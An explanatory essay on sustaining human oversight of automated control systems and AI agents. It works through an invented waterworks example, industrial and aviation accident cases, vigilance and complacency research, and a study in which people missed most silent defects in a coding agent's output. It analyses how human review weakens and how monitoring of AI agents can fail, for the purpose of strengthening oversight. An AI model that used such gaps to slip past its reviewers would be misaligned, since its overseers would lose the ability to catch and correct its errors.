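# Sustaining Human Oversight of Automated Control Systems over Time

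## What automatic limits and human review each do

An automated control system measures a process and adjusts it without waiting for a person. Such systems brake trains, fly airliners, regulate reactors and chemical plants, trade shares and meter drugs into patients. The newest are AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as editing files or making payments. Automatic limits and human review keep all these systems within safe bounds. Automatic limits enforce some rules directly, through a speed cap, a locked valve or a blocked command. Human reviewers cover the rest by approving actions, watching the system run or checking its records afterwards. An organisation has to divide the work between the two and maintain both for years. Human review can weaken because people who rarely find anything wrong tend to look less closely and lose practice.

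### The control loop and its constraints

Engineers describe an automated system as a control loop. A sensor measures the process, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the correction. The process responds, the sensor takes a new measurement, and the loop repeats. Every controller works from a model of the process's current state. In software this model may be a few stored variables, while for a human controller it is what the person thinks is happening.

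The example used from here on is an invented water-treatment works that supplies a town. Its figures are also invented and stay the same throughout. Sensors measure flow, cloudiness and chlorine, and an AI controller sets the pumps, valves and chemical doses. The controller makes 5,000 setting changes a day, about one every 17 seconds. Of these, 4,500 are trivial, such as a slight change in a pump's speed. Another 480 are costly but reversible, because a wrong dose may spoil a tank of water that the staff can still divert. The remaining 20 are hard to undo, chiefly because they release water into the town's mains. The staff can carefully review 120 changes a day, or 2.4 per cent of the total.

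In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) argues that many modern losses happen while every part works as its designers intended. Safety engineers traditionally assumed that accidents come from parts that fail, and they responded with spare parts, barriers and wider margins. Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Designers have to identify the constraints a system must satisfy, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and some control has to enforce each one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to her method of hazard analysis, counts maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as controls, along with interlocks (devices that block a dangerous combination of states).

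These controls form a hierarchy. Each level constrains the one below it and relies on feedback from that level to check that the constraint holds. The drinking water system in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800 people, had such a hierarchy. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from farm manure into one of the town's wells; more than 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. Leveson, Daouk and colleagues mapped the town's controls in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, using STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents arise. Chlorinators at the lowest level treated the water from each well. The operators above them were supposed to measure the remaining chlorine every day. Elected commissioners set the utility's policies, the provincial environment ministry issued guidelines and inspected waterworks, and the provincial government provided laws and budgets.

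During the days when bacteria were entering the well, the utility's foreman checked it without measuring the chlorine. The Walkerton Inquiry's *Summary of the Report* concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak. It traced their absence to shortcomings near the top of the hierarchy, in the ministry's approvals and inspections.

### Limits, and three forms of review

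An automatic limit is a rule that a machine enforces on a system's actions without human input. At the imagined works, one limit might cap the chlorine dose and another might close the outlet valve when chlorine falls too low. Such limits can apply to all 5,000 changes, at any hour.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that automatic limits suffice without human help only if the designers have formalised every situation in which the limits need to apply. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, the designers had not done this. During a restart in 2014, an automatic protection system closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped gas from a chemical reaction that nobody had foreseen, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The operators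 were in no position to compensate because, by Leveson's account, they had no training in starting up the plant and took the alarms and the swings in pressure for normal.

Human review is any check by a person of what the system does. Under prior approval, a person must agree before the system acts. In live monitoring, a person watches the system run and can step in. In a later audit, a person examines a sample or a record of past actions. All three draw on the same limited human attention. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring a check by multiplying the share of cases it covers, the share of errors it detects and the share of detected errors it corrects. If the works' staff picked their 120 changes at random, reviewers who caught and corrected every error in them would still deal with only 2.4 per cent of the controller's errors.

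Rules for waterworks combine the two kinds of safeguard. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically if the restart is manual. It makes an exception for plants that treat only groundwater and whose processes are not open to contamination. A needless shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, so it makes sense to let a machine stop the process and have a person restart it. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code*'s requirements include alarms for chemical doses outside the desired range, manual override of all plant operations and a daily visit by an operator.

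Much writing on the subject instead describes people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who takes a direct part in a process, a human on the loop as someone who oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human out of the loop as someone absent from it. The terms are common in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses "in the loop" for robots that can use force only on a human command, which is prior approval, and "on the loop" for robots that act under an operator who can override them, which is live monitoring.

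These labels describe a person's place in the process but not what the person can do there. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

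Manheim and Homewood divide the field differently, into control and oversight. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or while the system runs, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for review after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight mostly detects them, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid the next one. Live monitoring involves both, since watching is oversight and pressing the stop button is control. They accept that the classification depends partly on where management draws the system's boundary. Inspectors at the end of an automated production line oversee the line, but they are also a control if the system is defined to include them.

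| Safeguard | Example at the waterworks | Loop label | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | The outlet valve closes when chlorine is too low | Out of the loop | Control |
| Prior approval | An operator agrees before water enters the mains | In the loop | Control |
| Live monitoring | An operator watches the screens and can halt dosing | On the loop | Both |
| Later audit | A chemist goes through yesterday's dose changes | After the loop | Oversight |

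The distinction between control and oversight matters because oversight can prevent harm only if it has a control to act through. A chemist who discovers that yesterday's dose was wrong cannot recall water that the town has already drunk. Official usage of "oversight" is looser. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Manheim and Homewood would count much of that as control.

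### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why human review weakens. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working properly, either take over or call someone more experienced.

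Taking over from an automatic system requires physical skill at the controls, which deteriorates without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and correcting back. The operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Taking over also demands more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong with the process by then.

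Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even an operator with fresh skills needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build one, but a monitor who has to act at once has no time to do this.

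Bainbridge read vigilance studies going back to 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

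The last difficulty Bainbridge raised would remain even with a perfectly attentive operator. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle that question. She called the human monitor's job "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

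Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies of process operators and pilots; she did not measure operators' decline over time herself. She noted that frequent alarms give operators practice in ordinary work, so the argument applies most strongly to systems with few alarms. Automation can also help operators. In research she cites, an autopilot improved overall control in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, although manual control did better on a single loop. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge did not want to rely on an operator. She argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response whatever the expense, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

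Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent produces intermediate steps faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and repeated permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This position paper draws on other people's studies, and the direct evidence on agents is still early. Leveson likewise expects AI in process control to worsen the difficulties operators already have in supervising automation.

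### Risk, maturity and the weakening check

How much the weakening matters depends on what the system can do and on how much anyone knows about it. Risk here means how bad, how reversible and how fast an action's possible consequences are. A risk tier is a class of actions that are alike in these respects. The works' 20, 480 and 4,500 daily changes make up three tiers. Leveson instead uses "risk" to describe how well the controls enforce the safety constraints.

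Maturity is the amount of relevant evidence that this version of the system behaves well under the conditions it now meets. Time in service is not enough. At Moerdijk everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactors, because tests had once shown as much. The catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests, so Shell had good evidence about a catalyst it no longer used. (The "maturity model" in Manheim and Homewood is something else, a five-level rating of how well an organisation supervises its AI.)

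As a system's errors become rarer, the human check on it tends to weaken unless someone maintains it. Suppose the staff at the works check all 20 hard-to-undo changes every day, or 7,300 a year, and at first one in 100 is wrong, which makes 73 wrong changes a year. If the staff's catch rate, the share of wrong actions they stop, is 80 per cent, about 15 get through. The controller then improves until only one change in 10,000 is wrong, which is less than one a year. Because the staff now rarely see a mistake, they lose practice and attention, the managers shrink the team, and the catch rate falls to 20 per cent.

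The town is still much safer than it was, with an average of only 0.6 wrong changes a year getting through. Then a flood changes the river, and the controller's error rate returns to one in 100. At that rate, about 58 wrong changes a year would get past the staff, four times as many as at the beginning. The error and catch rates are invented, and a real works would have to measure its own. But while conditions hold, the staff's weaker checking does little harm, and the controller's good record hides it. The harm comes when conditions change and the town most needs the staff to catch the controller's errors.

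## Deciding which limits the machine enforces

An automatic limit on the chlorine dose at the imagined waterworks does not weaken over ten quiet years as the staff's attention does, provided someone maintains the limit and its setting still suits the river. But a limit can block the right action, and some dangers cannot be written as a rule. Designers therefore have to decide for each hazard whether to rely on an automatic limit, a person or both.

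### Five questions to ask about each hazard

The decision starts with a hazard, such as water with too little chlorine reaching the town, and the actions that could cause it. Five questions then help allocate the work.

| Question | Answer that favours an automatic limit | Answer that favours a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person have time to act? | No, harm follows within seconds or minutes | Yes, harm takes hours or days |
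| Can designers state the unsafe condition as a rule? | Yes, as a number or a forbidden combination | No, recognising it takes judgement |
| Can instruments detect it reliably? | Yes, independent sensors measure it directly | No, or people have better information |
| What does a wrong block cost? | Little, such as a delay | A great deal, because the block could itself be dangerous |
| Could an emergency require crossing the limit? | No | Yes |

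The time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble until nobody can prevent the harm. In that time, a person has to notice the sign, work out what it means and act. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies advise caution with AI that directly controls industrial equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If people have too little time to act and designers cannot write a rule for the machine to enforce, Bainbridge's advice against building a dangerous process applies.

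A rule can prevent unsafe operation without defining good operation. Chemists can name a chlorine dose that is never safe to drink, even though nobody can specify the ideal dose for every kind of river water. A limit can block unsafe doses while people judge the controller's choices below it. Many hazards therefore need both a limit and human judgment.

A limit also needs a trustworthy measurement. If it relies on the same sensor as the controller, one faulty reading can cause a wrong action and also keep the limit from blocking it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system that acted on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes a sturdier arrangement, in which the 777's flight computers compare three altimeters and use the middle reading. If one altimeter has failed and the other two then disagree by more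 than a preset amount, the computers discard both. Even several sensors do not help if one event disables them all. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, mentions lightning strikes that welded both of the vanes an aircraft used to measure the angle of the oncoming air.

How firm a limit should be depends mostly on whether wrongly blocking an action could be dangerous and whether an emergency might require crossing the limit. In either case, designers can keep the limit and let a person override it.

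Three actions at the imagined works show how the answers combine. The first, raising the chlorine dose, is one of the 480 costly but reversible changes, too many for the staff to approve one by one. A maximum dose is easy to state, and a meter on the chemical line can measure the dose independently of the controller. Wrongly blocking an increase usually does little harm, since the dose stays at the maximum. However, dirty floodwater uses up more chlorine than clear water, so an emergency might call for an unusually high dose. The works could therefore set two caps. An operator could lift the lower cap for a few hours, but nobody could lift the upper one, which marks the dose that would make the water unsafe to drink.

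Releasing water into the mains is one of the 20 changes that are hard to undo. An operator approves each release beforehand, but the chlorine level may fall once the water is flowing, and staff may then have only minutes to respond. Sensors can detect the fall, so a simple rule can close the outlet valve when chlorine drops below a minimum. But if the valve closed wrongly and the town's storage ran out, firefighters would lose their hydrants, and dirty groundwater could seep into pipes that had lost pressure. The works therefore needs both automatic closure and a manual override. The valve closes if two of three sensors read low, and two members of staff acting together can reopen it, for instance during a large fire, after warning the town to boil its water.

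After a chemical spill upstream, a person has to decide when to reopen the river intake. The danger depends on which chemical spilled and how far it has spread, and sensors for flow, cloudiness and chlorine cannot detect that danger. The works can use stored water for some hours, so people have time to decide. Requiring their approval still depends on an automatic limit that prevents the controller from opening the intake until someone agrees.

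### Knight Capital's missing limit

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, relied on people where every answer pointed to an automatic limit. On 1 August 2012 its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

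Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. In the days before 1 August, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server ran the old function. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

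Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected $2 million limit could have stopped the software almost at once.

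Staff also had a chance to prevent the loss before trading began. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them. Once the losses began, the technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

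The SEC had adopted a market-access rule against this danger in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Knight's monitoring tool registered positions only after a trade, so it could not block orders. The rule also requires regular reviews of the controls and a yearly certification by the chief executive. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

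The case is unusually clear under the five questions. People had seconds to act, and the unsafe condition could be expressed as a number. Part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete. Wrongly blocking orders would have delayed some trades, and it is hard to imagine an emergency that required billions of dollars in unplanned positions.

### The Therac-25's lost interlocks

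Knight's limit had no connection to the machine, whereas the limits on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, depended on the same computer whose mistakes they were meant to stop. The Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

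The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a metal target and filter stood between that beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the strong beam without the filter.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of them on the Therac-25 with software checks, so the computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position. Engineers later found related faults in the Therac-20's software, but that machine's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. This is good evidence that a limit should be independent of the system it guards.

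The operators had become a poor safeguard by then. When the software detected a lesser fault, it paused the treatment, and the operator could resume it up to five times by pressing "P" for "proceed". The error messages were cryptic and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

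On 26 July 1985, a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds of treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard procedure and pressed "P", but the machine stopped again the same way. After the fifth pause, it suspended the treatment. A hospital technician checked the machine and found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

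Canadian regulators then asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. A consultant to the clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time. Four more overdoses followed. In 1987 AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after one pulse if the radiation reached an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner note that such a circuit protects against software errors as well as hardware failures.

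### Limits that people can override

The "P" key was an override that took one keystroke, and the operator using it had no idea of the danger. Aircraft makers have thought much harder about overrides, and they disagree about them. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control inputs into electrical signals for the rudder and other control surfaces, so the computers can also keep the aircraft inside the envelope.

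Airbus has built firm limits into its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320 in 1988. Airbus (2023) lists limits on speed, pitch, bank and load, and one that keeps the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls, or loses lift. These limits still work after any single system failure, but pilots may lose some or all of them after several failures at once. In normal operation, when a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches up only as much as the computers allow.

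Boeing designed the 777 to make it harder, but not impossible, for pilots to exceed preset limits. Bartley calls this envelope protection, as opposed to envelope limiting. If a pilot banks the aircraft past a preset angle, a motor makes the control wheel much harder to turn, but the pilot can still bank further by applying more force.

The Airbus design lets a frightened pilot demand maximum performance at once without judging where the edge of the flight envelope lies. Rogers and his team flew simulated escapes from approaching terrain in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300 for the pilots' association. They found no clear difference in what the two aircraft could do, but pilots aiming for a particular recovery achieved it faster and more consistently in the Airbus.

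US Airways Flight 1549 supports the same argument, with a qualification. On 15 January 2009 an A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its findings in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). In a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the NTSB noted that the limits had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but had also weakened his inputs in the last 50 feet, although the wings were still about 3.5 degrees short of their maximum angle. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states more directly that the protection inhibited the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown.

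Airbus also reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The figure is the manufacturer's own, and it cannot settle the argument with Boeing because Airbus names Boeing's 777 among the aircraft with such protection, and newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways.

Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. The A320's computers limit the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), but regulations require the structure to withstand 50 per cent more. Rogers estimated how much room this leaves by multiplying the aircraft's weight by the load in g. An A320 that weighs 169,750 pounds at take-off must withstand 424,375 pounds at 2.5 g, or about 636,560 pounds with the 50 per cent margin. Near the end of a flight, at 130,000 pounds, the aircraft would not reach that higher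 figure until 4.9 g. Rogers called the analysis basic, and a pilot could not count on every part of the aircraft to hold at that load.

China Airlines Flight 006 went that far on 19 February 1985. The Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before the captain stabilised it. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the highest recorded loads as 4.8 g and 5.1 g. The forces tore off parts of the tail, but all 274 people on board survived.

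The incident is weaker evidence for overrides than it first appears. Both peaks came while the aircraft was in cloud and the captain did not know which way up it was. He regained control only when the aircraft emerged at about 11,000 feet and he saw the horizon. Pulling hard slowed the descent, but he may not have needed more than 2.5 g to recover. A firm limit on bank angle might also have stopped the roll before the dive began. The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor his instruments and named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

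After their test flights, Rogers and his team still preferred Boeing's approach, as one might expect from a pilots' union. They acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and suggested a compromise, a firm limit that the pilot can turn off with a switch.

Designers can choose more easily if they ask what happens beyond each limit. A wing produces less lift past the stalling angle, so hardly any emergency requires a pilot to go there. A firm limit at that angle has almost no drawback, as long as the sensors are right and the computers do not intervene too early. An aircraft usually has some spare strength past its load limit, and a pilot about to hit a mountain would want to use it. The same reasoning applies to the two chlorine caps at the waterworks.

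An override should also take enough effort that nobody uses it by habit. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90 airliner, the pilot gets emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar, which is hard to do absent-mindedly. A confirmation box that appears often offers much less protection, because of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If operators override a limit every day, either the limit is set wrong or the system behind it needs repair. Every override is also a bypass, so the organisation should record who used it and why.

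### When conditions change

A firm limit on an A320 contributed to an accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. To keep pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the computers blocked it until both main wheels carried enough weight. Rogers recounts that the aircraft landed on a wet runway in bad weather and skimmed over the water. The wheels carried too little weight, so the computers treated the aircraft as still flying and blocked the systems that should have slowed it. By the time those systems became available, too little runway remained. The limit worked as its designers specified, but they had assumed that an aircraft on the ground presses down on both wheels. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements, such as overlooked conditions, rather than from coding errors.

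Some assumptions become false over time. Knight's share counter was an automatic limit that stopped Power Peg correctly until the firm moved the counter. CISA warns that an AI model can lose accuracy when a plant changes its production process or when the model receives data unlike its training data.

Staff soon notice a limit that has become too tight, because it blocks things they need to do, but one that has become too loose is much harder to spot. Suppose the works chose its minimum chlorine level when water took at most two hours to reach the farthest house. Chlorine decays in the pipes, so if the town expands, the water may reach the new houses with too little left. Staff at the works would see no sign of this, because the sensors there would give their usual readings and the outlet valve would stay open.

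A later team can catch such a change more easily if the people who set the limit wrote down their assumptions. A useful record also lists the signs that would show that an assumption is false.

| Entry in the record | Example: minimum chlorine level at the outlet |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Bacteria survive in the water on its way to the town |
| Rule | The valve closes when two of three sensors read below the minimum |
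| Reason for the setting | Enough chlorine remains when the water reaches the farthest house |
| Assumptions | The journey takes at most two hours, and the river gets no warmer than in past summers |
| Signs that an assumption has failed | Low chlorine at the farthest tap, a new housing estate, a record river temperature |
| Person responsible | The chief chemist, who reviews the setting within a week of any such sign |

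Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The SEC found that they had also documented too little of their reasoning for later reviewers to notice the gap.

AECL wrote down its assumptions in a safety analysis in March 1983. The analysis excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. Anyone who reread the analysis after the Hamilton overdose could have seen that this figure left out programming errors. AECL instead suspected a faulty switch, could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its modifications had made the system at least 100,000 times safer.

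Someone should therefore have to reopen the record after events such as an accident, a near miss or a new software version. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. The firm corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from any other system. In August 2012 another system sent erroneous orders, and the controls did not stop them.

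## Measuring how much human review catches

The staff at the imagined waterworks sign off all 20 hard-to-undo changes every day. The signatures show that someone looked, but the town is safer only if the staff stop the wrong changes. How much safer depends on the share of wrong changes they catch. If they catch 20 per cent, four in five still get through, however many people sign the form.

Ordinary records don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because they list only the errors that were caught. If the staff stopped 15 wrong changes last year, they may have caught 80 per cent of about 19 errors or 20 per cent of 75. Waiting for the missed errors to come to light would take too long. Once only one change in 10,000 is wrong, the works would need about 68 years to collect 50 errors. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors and count how many the reviewers find, and an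 organisation can test its own reviewers in the same way.

The catch rate also has to be read alongside the share of correct actions that reviewers stop, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error but cut off the town's water. Even if reviewers stopped only 3 per cent of correct actions, they would hold up about 219 of the works' 7,300 hard-to-undo changes a year.

### Attention during a long watch

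In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He built a test that imitated the radar's sweeping line and published the results in 1948. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step every second, and had only to report when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in 100.

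Observers missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break restored it fully. In one version of the test, a telephone message after an hour encouraged observers to try harder, and they improved sharply. In another, they were told in advance to expect more skips when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, attribute the telephone call's effect to the interruption. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing helped, but urging them to be especially attentive did not.

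The decline is real but may be modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. He concluded that the loss due to attention was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He considered the data weak because most studies gave people little practice and few measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began. If Teichner is right, a long shift alone would not lower the waterworks staff's catch rate from 80 per cent to 20.

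Psychologists also disagree about what declines. An observer may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may demand more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate describe a long dispute between these two explanations. They also describe a third possibility that is harder to separate from them, which is that for parts of the watch, the observer is not looking. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Hearing that false alarms are welcome may be enough for an operator who sees an odd reading and hesitates to report it, but it won't help one whose mind has wandered.

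### Steady automation and rare errors

Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on, but people who supervise automation often check it less because it is usually right, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The computer detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

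*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the experiment with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer corrected either 14 or nine of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice each of the others. The number corrected stayed the same throughout for one group and changed between blocks for the other. The experimenters had warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable. Both groups started at a similar level, but the group with the changing computer was soon catching more than 80 per cent of the remaining malfunctions, while the other group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters turned the automation off. The group that had worked with the steady computer improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

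Surprisingly, people with a steady computer checked it no better when it corrected only nine of the 16 malfunctions than when it corrected 14. Within this range, they seem to have relaxed because the computer was predictable, whether or not it was good. Most industrial controllers are far steadier than the changeable computer in the experiment.

The participants were also busy with other tasks. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a second experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. A catch rate measured on reviewers with nothing else to do may therefore be higher than the rate in a control room where reviewers also answer the telephone and fill in forms.

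People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even without automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a task resembling X-ray luggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

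Some of those misses were accidental key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who almost never see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and sometimes press the key before they can stop themselves. When the experimenters let people correct their last answer, the misses fell sharply. This result is a good reason to provide an "undo" button, which is a simple safeguard.

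Slips are a less convincing explanation for radiologists, who are not timed. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. Because the images were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

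People miss even rarer targets more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. At the waterworks, one wrong change in 10,000 is 0.01 per cent, well below that lower threshold. A catch rate that falls to 20 per cent therefore no longer seems far-fetched, although judging a chemical dose is different from spotting a knife in a picture.

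In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on people who work with automation. They found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Both groups also showed automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

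### People overseeing AI agents

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work often has to work out what could be wrong before looking for it, whereas a radiologist already knows roughly what a tumour looks like. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks to do with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

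Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so asking them whether their checking had worked would have missed most of the failures.

In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise it.

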